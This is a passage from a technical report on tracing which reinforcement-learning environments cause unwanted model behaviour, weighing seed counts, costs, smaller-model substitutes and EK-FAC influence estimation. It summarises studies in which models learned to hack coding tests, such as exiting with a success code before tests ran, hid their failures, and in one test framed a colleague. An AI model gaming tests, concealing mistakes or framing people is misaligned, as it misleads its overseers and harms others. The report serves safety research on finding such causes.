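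Small pilot studies also tend to underestimate σ. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an unluckily low estimate from a five-run pilot would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per arm when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. In the reference case, 20 control branches would cost $1.4 million.

### Better estimates of the variation

Feng and colleagues provide much better evidence because they repeated the same training 20 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Failure disclosure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across the runs, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 0.340 to 0.490. They rewarded correct answers but never directly rewarded the model for admitting a failure, so training could move disclosure in either direction.

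The table gives their results as approximate standard deviations. Twenty values from a bell curve typically span about 3.7 standard deviations, and eight span about 2.8. The figures marked ≈ use this rule, so they are rougher than standard deviations calculated from the individual runs.

| Training runs | Behaviour, lowest to highest | Standard deviation | Runs per arm to detect a change of 0.2 |
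|---|---|---|---|
| Nautiyal, 1.5B, 3 runs | 0.40–1.00 | 0.30 | 36 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, 20 runs | 0.257–0.903 | ≈0.17 | 12 |
| Feng and colleagues, OLMo 1B, 20 runs | 0.072–0.903 | ≈0.22 | 19 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 32B, 8 runs | 0.056–0.628 | ≈0.20 | 16 |
| Feng and colleagues, branches from the midpoint, 8 sets of 10 | 0.11–0.88 in the widest set | 0.10 (median) | 4 |

The 32-billion-parameter runs used a prompt to ask for failure reports, whereas the smaller models had learned to give them through supervised training. The share of puzzles solved also varied more at this size, from 0.302 to 0.619. Still, these runs give little reason to expect that size alone makes models behave more consistently.

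The branches started from the same saved state at step 150 of 300, with the same data order, and differed only in the random sampling of later rollouts. Their median standard deviation was 0.10. Branching can therefore save compute in two ways, because each run is shorter and the developer may need fewer of them. But fewer runs aren't guaranteed to be enough, because the widest set has a standard deviation of about 0.25 by the same rule, which would require 25 runs per arm.

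Runs branched from a checkpoint halfway through training vary less than full runs, partly because they share the first half of training. A developer who wants to know whether the environment would usually cause the behaviour also needs runs from the start.

Other experiments found much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds. The standard deviation of the pass rate was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. At the larger size, the rates of specific failure types had standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.3 points. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search model five times and found a standard deviation of 0.008 in its average accuracy.

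These were measures of task performance, which the reward acts on directly. To test whether weaker guidance leads to more variation, Feng and colleagues taught a model the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. When a marker in the prompt showed when to use it, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

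The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the kind of behaviour. If an environment directly rewards a hack, most runs may learn it, and a few seeds could be enough. A side effect that no reward controls, such as hiding mistakes, probably needs many more seeds.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) measured one such side effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. The model learned to cheat while training on coding problems with incorrect tests, and was then scored on its misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs of a version first trained on documents describing cheating as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55. These ranges suggest standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.09. The score averages ten measures, which tends to reduce variation, so a developer tracing just one of these behaviours might need more runs.

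The formula also works poorly if a behaviour tends to be either fully present or absent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that some runs of the same model began to misbehave several hundred steps later than others, and some never misbehaved in 2,000 steps. The average curve didn't match any individual run. The developer can instead count the runs in which the behaviour appears. If it appears in 70% of runs with the environment and 30% without it, detecting the difference takes about 21 runs in each condition.

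### What a more precise measure can and cannot do

A behaviour measured on a limited number of prompts varies for two reasons:

variance of the measured result = variance between runs + p(1 − p) / m

Here p is the true share of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and m is the number of independent test prompts. More prompts reduce only the second term.

Nautiyal used 20 prompts. At p = 0.4, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard deviation of 0.11, but averaged over his three runs, this noise accounts for only about 8% of the variance. Without it, detecting a change of 0.2 would take 33 runs instead of 36.

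Testing each run on more prompts helps more when results vary little between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10 and p is about 0.5, the developer needs 9 runs per arm with 20 prompts per run and about 4 with 1,000. Extra test prompts take almost no compute compared with extra branches.

Small tests can be misleading. One checkpoint of Verma's search model answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly, but only 55.6% in a test with 500. The 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

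A continuous score can also reduce evaluation noise. The developer can measure the probability the model gives to the unwanted response, which provides more information per prompt than recording whether the model produces it. The developer still needs several runs, because retraining can change these probabilities too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that even in supervised fine-tuning, variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually quote.

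Some training methods make runs more consistent. Verma found that a model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between seeds as one with 16-bit weights, which reduced the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7. Feng and colleagues made failure disclosure much more consistent by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, though their 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer puzzles. These methods are useful for tracing if the original run used them. Adding them only to the ablations and controls would show what the environment does under a different training method.

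### Testing 50 environments at once

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 50 environments that did not cause the behaviour would wrongly flag 2.5 of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend considering, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 50 environments, each test must meet a threshold of 0.001, and the value 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29, which more than doubles the number of runs needed. For five suspected environments, the threshold is 0.01 and the value is 2.58.

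The next table gives the runs per arm and the total cost for branches from 80% in the reference case, with one control arm shared by all the environments.

| Standard deviation and change to detect | One suspect | Five suspects | All 50 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, change of 0.5 | 6 runs, $0.8 million | 9 runs, $3.8 million | 13 runs, $46 million |
| 0.3, change of 0.2 | 36 runs, $5.0 million | 53 runs, $22 million | 77 runs, $275 million |
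| 0.1, change of 0.2 | 4 runs, $0.6 million | 6 runs, $2.5 million | 9 runs, $32 million |

These figures are slightly low for the smallest experiments, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. With many environments, the developer can estimate the standard deviation from all the arms together. Similarly, when Khatri and colleagues tested the components of their training recipe, they repeated only the full recipe, three times, and used the variation between those runs to judge the others.

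By this standard, the $10.5 million plan with three seeds is weak. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a change would have to be 1.0 to have an 80% chance of being detected after the correction, which means the behaviour would have to go from appearing on every prompt to appearing on none. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a change of 0.34 is enough.

Three runs per arm are also too few for a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences from every other way of dividing the same runs into two groups. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible p-value in a one-sided test is 0.05. Jose and Stastny's comparison of four runs with five gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with 126 divisions. That would still miss the 0.001 threshold for 50 tests, which two groups of seven could meet.

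Every comparison uses the control branches, so adding more of them can reduce the total number needed. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a change of 0.2, the developer could use 35 control branches and 5 for each of the 50 environments. This would take 285 branches instead of 459 and cost $20 million instead of $32 million.

A two-stage test can be cheaper still. The developer first runs three branches for each environment, which costs $10.5 million, and picks the five environments whose removal lowered the behaviour most. Testing these again with six new branches each and six controls costs $2.5 million. The second stage needs new runs because some environments will have reached the top five by luck. If one environment causes a change of 0.2, it should reach the top five about 98% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only about 43% of the time when the standard deviation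 is 0.3.

If a single environment causes the behaviour on its own, the developer can also remove environments in groups, halving the list of candidates each time, and find it in about six rounds instead of testing all 50 separately.

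## Can smaller models or shorter runs stand in for full-size ones?

Testing all 50 environments separately costs $32 million in the reference case, even when runs vary so little that nine branches per arm are enough. Running the same 459 branches with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $860,000. To cut the cost, a developer can also shorten the runs, train a small add-on instead of all the weights, or use a small model to compute the gradients for attribution. Showing that the full-size model would give the same answer is harder, and most of the evidence concerns supervised training or task scores, not unwanted behaviour.

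The table gives the cost of one run or one candidate pass at the reference case's chip speeds.

| Method | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full run, 300B model | 117,000 | $350,000 |
| Same run, 32B model | 12,400 | $37,000 |
| Same run, 8B model | 3,100 | $9,300 |
| First half of the run, 300B model | 58,000 | $175,000 |
| Full run with an adapter, 300B model | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| Candidate pass, 300B model | 50,000 | $150,000 |
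| Candidate pass, 8B model | 1,300 | $4,000 |
| Candidate pass, 0.6B model | 100 | $300 |

The figures for small models are probably too low. Tools and sandboxes take just as long to respond to a small model as to a large one, and in published runs, parameter counts predict GPU-hours poorly.

### Smaller models

The best-controlled evidence comes from pre-training. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets, to see whether the datasets that worked best for a small model also worked best for the largest one. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, which used 1/175 of the largest model's training compute, generally correlated highly with the largest model's losses. For the 40-million-parameter model, which used 1/370 of the compute,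 the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

Even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, their losses tracked those of the largest model. This is another reason to measure the probability of the unwanted response, which may shift before the behaviour becomes visible.

An 8-billion-parameter substitute uses 37.5 times less compute than the reference model, which is well within the range that Khaddaj and colleagues tested. But they compared entirely different datasets, and removing one of 50 environments is a much smaller change. Their models also all learned from existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning each model learns from its own attempts, so a small model and a large one can learn different things from the same environment.

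Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning eight times, using the same settings but a different source of tasks each time. Average scores on three agent benchmarks differed by up to 7.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points between repeats of the same run. Their main run took 24 A100 chips about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. A model of this size can therefore reveal differences between environments with relatively little compute, at least in task performance. Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the recipe would work at 32 billion parameters.

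They did apply their supervised training recipe at 32 billion parameters as well as 8 billion, and the larger model beat the strongest earlier model trained on open data by 3.9 points. But the best number of task sources to mix may depend on scale. In the 8-billion-parameter tests, mixing the four best sources scored slightly higher than mixing eight. In the 32-billion-parameter tests, which also used ten times as much data, mixing eight scored higher on all three benchmarks, though the differences were small enough to be noise.

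The small model also needs earlier training comparable to the full-size model's. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, its average score rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first gave the model supervised training on agent tasks, reinforcement learning raised its score from 15.1% to 21.7%. A developer who skipped the supervised stage could wrongly conclude that training in the environment has almost no effect.

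Using a substitute from the same model family probably matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many unrelated tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. The Gemma model had already gone through instruction training and the Qwen model had not, so family may not be the only cause. The effects outside the training domain, which are the ones that interest a developer tracing a side effect, were the least consistent.

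### Shorter runs

A shortened run keeps the full-size model and stops early. To predict the rest of the run, a developer can fit a curve to the results so far. Khatri and colleagues use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the eventual ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

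They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of smaller runs also predicted the next 8,000. Across three repeats of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02. But the training method that was ahead early on did not always finish ahead. Small batches, for example, performed better at first but reached a lower ceiling.

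These tests used new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested other domains, fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs and then continuing the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. A good early fit did not guarantee a good prediction, because a curve with a ceiling and one without fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well and diverged only later. Neither group fitted a curve to an unwanted behaviour, and the method would work poorly for a behaviour that appears suddenly.

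The developer can avoid extrapolation if the behaviour appeared early in the original run. Suppose saved checkpoints show that it appeared between 30% and 40% of the way through the run's compute. An ablation that branches at 20% and stops at 40% costs $70,000, the same as a branch from 80% to the end. It covers the period when the model acquired the behaviour, and the developer can compare the result with the original run's 40% checkpoint. The ablation can't show whether another environment would have taught the same behaviour later.

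### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where A has only r rows and B has only r columns. If W is 16,384 by 16,384, it has 268 million entries. With r = 32, A and B together have about 1 million, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, the reference model would have about 1.2 billion trainable parameters, and the part of a checkpoint that changes would take up about 14 gigabytes instead of 3.6 TB.

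The saving in compute is much smaller. An ordinary update takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about 2 of which go into computing the gradients of the weights. An adapter avoids nearly all of this work, which leaves about two thirds of the computation. Hugging Face's guide to using adapters, *LoRA Without Regret*, also gives a figure of about 67%.

With adapters, updates in the reference case would take 33,000 GPU-hours instead of 50,000. Sampling would still take 67,000 because the full model has to generate every token, and scoring and tools would cost the same, so the whole run would cost 14% less. If updates used only 16% of the chips, as in Microsoft AI's largest job, the saving would be about 5%. Adapters help more with logged rollouts, where they reduce the cost of a full replay from $150,000 to $100,000.

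Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters match full training in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. The company expected this because reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the 5 million rollouts in the reference case provide at most 5 million bits of reward information, far less than 1.2 billion parameters can hold. However, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

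An adapter that performs as well as full fine-tuning may still have different side effects. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures. The developer should therefore compare an adapter ablation with an adapter run that keeps all the environments, not with the original run. If there is only one suspect environment, this extra control run uses more compute than the adapter saves.

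### Gradients from a small reference model

For gradient attribution, a developer can run the candidate pass on a small model that reads the large model's rollouts. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this with supervised training data in *Follow the Gradient*. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to compute gradients for 939,343 training examples and for a set of unsafe responses, then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses. To save time, they computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. Computing the gradients for the training examples took about an hour on eight H100s, which would cost about $25 at the reference price.

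They then trained larger models on the remaining data and attacked them with text strings optimised to make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. With three seeds per model, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. It fell from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model, each with about 1 billion parameters. When a language model chose the same share of data to remove, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46% respectively. They also report an improvement for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

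So a small model's gradients can identify data that affects larger models from other families. But the largest model in the experiment was only about 13 times the size of the small one, whereas the reference case's model is 500 times the size of a 0.6-billion-parameter substitute.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested a wider size gap using image classifiers. They measured attribution accuracy by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, computing attribution scores from models 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19, although 0.21 is already a weak correlation.

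Tracing a less obvious connection was much less reliable. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link the harmful responses to the insecure code that caused them, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen using gradients from the misaligned models, but 0.431 and 0.552 using gradients from the same models before the insecure-code training.

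Using another model's responses as the query could also fail. When the misaligned Qwen model processed the Mistral model's harmful responses, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning that secure examples usually scored higher than insecure ones. When the Mistral model processed the Qwen model's responses, the AUC stayed at 0.832. Among Qwen models not trained on insecure code, the AUC was 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.590 at 14 billion and 0.552 at 32 billion.

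A small reference model probably needs to have the behaviour before its gradients can be used to trace where the behaviour came from. One untested option is to train it first on some of the large model's logged rollouts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a million rollouts would cost about $800 in the reference case.

### When the substitute never finds the exploit

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. Each environment in the reference case supplies 100,000 rollouts. If the large model finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the exploit will appear about 100 times, which gives training many instances to reward. If a small model finds it once in a million attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that it will appear in the run at all.

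Training can make rare strategies common. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 attempts per question from their Qwen model before training with 16 after. On one coding question, all 16 earlier attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used binary search. The original model may have used binary search occasionally, but too rarely to show up in 16 attempts, and a weaker model might never have tried it.

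Conversely, a small model may be unable to solve tasks that the large model solves honestly, and may learn to cheat because that is its only way to earn a reward.

Attempts to reproduce one result in several models show how much the choice of model can matter. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat in coding environments also became misaligned elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and adapter training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their coding environment allowed three hacks, one of which ended the program with a success code before the tests could run.

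In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention them. The misalignment score combines results from several tests. The last column of the table gives this score for the two document-trained runs of each model that learned to hack.

| Model | Hacks described in the prompt | Hacks described only in training documents | Misalignment score |
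|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7B | Learned to hack | Both runs learned to hack | 12.8%, 10.0% |
| Olmo, 32B | Learned to hack, though one run later stopped | Both runs learned to hack | 6.3%, 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | Learned to hack | Neither run learned to hack | — |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | Learned to hack in most runs | Neither run learned to hack | — |

Hacking reproduced widely, but misalignment reproduced only partly. Most of the increase in misalignment came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other, while its rates on the other tests were 10% or less. A comparison version trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned, which makes it less clear how much of the increase came from hacking.

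The smallest model learned to hack from documents and the largest did not, but size alone does not explain these results. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models started from earlier checkpoints. Golechha and colleagues also had to increase exploration during training and choose harder problems to get consistent hacking.

If a developer had used GPT-OSS 120B with the training documents as a substitute for a model that had learned to hack, removing the coding environment would not have changed the substitute's behaviour. The developer could then have wrongly concluded that the environment had not caused the problem.

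### What a negative result shows

The developer should first train the substitute on all the environments, as a control, and check that the behaviour appears. If it doesn't, the ablations cannot show which environment caused it, however many seeds they use. If the substitute is a shortened run, the behaviour must be present in the control by the time the run stops.

If the behaviour appears in the smaller model or shorter run, and removing an environment leaves it unchanged across enough seeds, then the substitute can learn the behaviour without that environment. The full-size model may still have learned it there, through an exploit the substitute never found. Removing an environment would also have no effect if other environments teach the same behaviour, and this is true at full size too.

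Suppose there are five equally likely suspects, and one of them taught the behaviour. Each has a 20% chance of being the cause. Assume that a test on a small model flags the true cause 60% of the time and an innocent environment 5% of the time. If it flags an environment, the probability that this environment is the cause rises to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If it does not flag the environment, the probability falls to

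0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

The 60% is a guess, since no published experiment has measured how often an ablation on a small model identifies the environment that caused a large model's unwanted behaviour. With these numbers, a positive result is a good reason to run a full-size branch, but a negative result only halves the suspicion that the environment is responsible. A low score from a small reference model's gradients should reduce that suspicion even less if the small model has never shown the behaviour.

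## What does influence estimation with EK-FAC cost?

Computing gradients on the full-size model avoids the risk that a smaller substitute never learned the behaviour. EK-FAC makes the curvature calculation affordable, so the main cost is the pass over candidate rollouts. In the reference case, this pass costs about $150,000 for every rollout, or about $3,000 for a sample of 2,000 rollouts from each environment.

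### The influence formula

The influence of a rollout z on a query f is

influence of z = −∇f ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Both gradients, ∇f for the query and ∇ℓ(z) for the rollout's training loss, come from the same checkpoint. A positive result means giving the rollout more weight in training would increase f. Removing the rollout has the opposite effect, so the removal formula in the first section has no minus sign.

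The middle factor also differs from the earlier formula, which used the Hessian H. In a model that has not reached the lowest point of its loss, H can have zero or negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and H may not have an inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which has no negative eigenvalues, and adds a small number λ, the damping, to its diagonal so that the inverse always exists.

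In a language model, G describes how strongly each change in the parameters alters the model's predictions. It doesn't depend on rewards, so a developer can compute it after reinforcement learning just as they would after pre-training. But Grosse and colleagues studied only pre-trained models. They expected fine-tuned models to be harder to analyse, because their final weights depend heavily on tendencies of the optimiser that influence functions don't account for.

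G is the same size as H, so it is also far too large to store. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting G would take about 2.7 × 10³⁴ FLOP, nearly 300 billion times as much as the reference run.

Older methods avoid forming G by approximating the product of its inverse and the query gradient in small steps, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient. LiSSA, the usual choice for neural networks, often needs thousands of steps and has to start again for every query. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several methods on a model with about 1.6 million parameters and 500 candidate examples. LiSSA took 1.25 hours per query, and conjugate gradient, another iterative method, took 15 minutes.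 EK-FAC took 1.17 hours to set up and then 3.6 seconds per query. Including setup, its total time was lower than LiSSA's from the first query and lower than conjugate gradient's from the fifth.

### EK-FAC step by step

A layer's weight matrix turns d input values, called activations, into p outputs, so it has d × p weights. If d and p are both 16,384, the part of G for this one matrix has 7.2 × 10¹⁶ entries. EK-FAC makes this manageable by assuming that different weight matrices don't interact, and that a layer's activations are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The part of G for each matrix then becomes

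G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the d × d covariance matrix of the activations and S is the p × p covariance matrix of the output gradients. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. The two small matrices together have about 540 million entries.

The developer first estimates A and S by running the model forwards and backwards on a sample of the training data. The target tokens for this step must come from the model's own predictions, not from the rollouts, so the gradients differ from those in the candidate pass and the developer can't use one set for both.

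*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 documents to fit each model's factors. With 100,000 rollouts, or 2% of the reference case's data, this first step takes 1,300 to 2,100 GPU-hours. The lower figure assumes square weight matrices, and the higher one assumes matrices with one side four times as long as the other, which have larger covariance matrices for the same number of weights.

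The next step is to find the eigenvectors of every A and S. Along these directions, the activations (for A) or output gradients (for S) are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector of a Kronecker product combines one eigenvector from each factor, so decomposing the small matrices also decomposes the large one. The decompositions take 30 to 220 GPU-hours, assuming about 10n³ operations for a matrix of width n and GPUs running at a thousandth of their peak speed.

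EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in each direction. The values from A and S rely on the independence assumption, so the developer runs the model over the sample again and measures the average squared gradient along each of the d × p combined directions. Grosse and colleagues used the gradient of the whole sequence for this step because the first step wrongly treats tokens as independent. This second pass takes 1,700 to 2,400 GPU-hours.

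The developer performs these three steps only once per checkpoint. For each query, the developer then computes the gradient ∇f and multiplies it by the inverse of G + λI, an operation called preconditioning. This involves rotating the gradient into the basis given by the eigenvectors, dividing each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and rotating the result back. For a query based on one 8,000-token response, computing and preconditioning the gradient takes less than five GPU-minutes. A query that averages over 1,000 such responses takes about 10 GPU-hours.

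Finally, the candidate pass computes the gradient of each rollout and its inner product with the preconditioned query.

| Step | How often | GPU-hours in the reference case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the covariance matrices | Once per checkpoint | 1,300–2,100 | $4,000–$6,300 |
| Find the eigenvectors | Once per checkpoint | 30–220 | $80–$670 |
| Correct the eigenvalues | Once per checkpoint | 1,700–2,400 | $5,000–$7,300 |
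| Compute and precondition a query gradient | Once per query | under 0.1 | under $1 |
| Candidate pass over all rollouts | Once per batch of queries | 50,000 | $150,000 |

Preconditioning the 5 million rollout gradients instead of the query gradient would give the same influence scores but add between 137,000 and 341,000 GPU-hours, more than the original training run used.

The damping value λ also affects the results. Bao and colleagues found that with a large λ, influence scores behave much like plain inner products of gradients, with no curvature correction. A developer who is unsure which value to use can precondition the same query with several values and include all the results in one batch.

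### How much space the factors take up

For each weight matrix, the developer stores two eigenvector matrices, with d² and p² entries, and the corrected eigenvalues, of which there are dp. Compared with the dp weights themselves, this takes up

(d² + p² + dp) / dp = d/p + p/d + 1

times as much space. The ratio is 3 for a square matrix and 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25 when one side is four times as long as the other. In many language models, the matrices in the attention layers are square and those in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, have roughly the 4-to-1 shape.

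For 300 billion parameters, the factors contain between 900 billion and 1.6 trillion numbers. In 32-bit precision they take up 3.6 to 6.3 TB and cost $72 to $126 a month to store, about as much as one or two of the full checkpoints needed for branching.

Ruis and colleagues report much higher ratios. They estimated about 70 billion EK-FAC parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for a 35-billion-parameter model, or about 10 and 9 times the model's size. The formula gives at most 37 billion and 184 billion. They don't break down their totals, but they may have counted the original covariance matrices as well as the eigenvectors. That would add another d² + p² entries, raising the ratio at the 4-to-1 shape from 5.25 to 9.5 and the totals to 67 billion and 333 billion.

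The match is only suggestive. The factors cover only the MLP layers, which contain part of each model's weights, so the ratio for those layers must have been even higher. Longer, narrower matrices would also raise the ratio. The developer can delete the covariance matrices after computing the eigenvectors, but storing both during fitting would take 6 to 11.4 TB in the reference case.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the factors take up about as much space as in a dense model of the same total size, because every expert has its own weight matrices. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so the developer may need a larger sample to estimate each expert's covariance matrices.

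One set of factors is enough if reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. Bao and colleagues had to fit one set for each stage to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pre-training data. If a developer trains further after the run under investigation, as Microsoft AI did when it combined its specialist models, it might also need a second set, which would double the one-off work and the storage.

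### How Grosse and colleagues made it affordable

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In a chart of running times on small tasks, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over ten queries, even counting the time to fit its factors.

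The remaining bottleneck was computing the gradients of the training data. Doing this for an entire pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training itself, at an estimated cost of millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat the computation for every query.

Their first solution was to filter the candidates with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by how many distinctive words they share with a query. They then computed gradients only for the 10,000 best matches. The drawback is that this filter favours text with the same words as the query. In the largest model, many of the most influential sequences were related to the query by theme and shared few words with it.

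This bias is a serious problem for tracing environments. A model might learn to hide its mistakes while fixing code and later do the same when answering medical questions. A text search based on the medical answers would probably rank the coding rollouts low. It would also select a different share of each environment's rollouts, so environments could not be compared fairly by their total scores. Bao and colleagues filtered by similarity of meaning instead of shared words, but this could still miss the coding rollouts.

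The second solution was to process many queries in one pass, since the gradient of a training example doesn't depend on the query. In the reference case, computing the gradient of one rollout takes 48,000 FLOP per parameter, while comparing it with one query takes 2. Comparing it with a hundred queries would therefore add about 0.4% to the computation.

Memory is the obstacle, because a hundred uncompressed query gradients of 600 gigabytes each would take 60 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues compressed each query by replacing its gradient matrices with rank-32 approximations, which store each matrix as the product of two narrow ones. For square matrices of width 16,384, this reduces each query to about 2.3 gigabytes and a hundred queries to about 230 gigabytes. In their 52-billion-parameter model, the approximation barely changed the influence scores, and they could keep hundreds of queries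 in memory.

To save more memory on the largest model, they split each covariance matrix into two blocks and ignored correlations between them. This would reduce the storage for the factors in the reference case from 3.6–6.3 TB to 2.4–3.8 TB, and four blocks would reduce it to 1.8–2.5 TB. Ruis and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses on a model with 124 million parameters. When they compressed only the queries, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the uncompressed method. Also splitting the matrices into two blocks lowered the correlation to 0.95, and using four blocks lowered it to 0.93. They used two blocks for their 7-billion-parameter model and four for their 35-billion-parameter model.

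These savings let researchers search large samples of pre-training data. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments. At the reference case's chip speeds, one such scan with the 52-billion-parameter model would take about 1,100 GPU-hours. Ruis and colleagues compared 5 million documents with 100 queries in one pass, which would take about 370 GPU-hours for their larger model. A full candidate pass in the reference case is about 45 times as large as the Grosse scan and 135 times as large as the Ruis scan.

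### What current software can do

In *DATTRI-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed four software libraries computing influences on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Each test used 512 training sequences of 512 tokens and four Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The timings include fitting the factors and scoring the sequences but not loading the model. The table gives the training sequences processed per second with EK-FAC. A dash means the model did not fit in memory.

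| Library | Size of factors | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 64 × 64 | 337 | 116 | 83.9 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 64 × 64 | 49.9 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 12.2 | 6.9 | — |
| Kronfluence | Full | 8.3 | 1 | — | — | — | — |
| Bergson | Full | 2.9 | 1 | 0.5 | — | — | — |

The two fastest libraries used smaller factors than the full ones described above. They multiplied the activations and output gradients by random matrices, which reduced each to 64 numbers per token, then fitted the curvature in this smaller space. For the 560 weight matrices analysed in the 110-billion-parameter model, these factors would take up about 28 megabytes, compared with terabytes for the full version. The speed at 110 billion parameters therefore doesn't show that full EK-FAC works at that size.

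With full factors, Kronfluence ran out of memory at 7 billion parameters and Bergson at 14 billion. At 7 billion parameters and one sequence at a time, Bergson used about 440 gigabytes across the four GPUs, while dattri-LLM with its small factors used 28.5 gigabytes on one. At 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM used about 476 of the 564 gigabytes available, mostly for the model itself.

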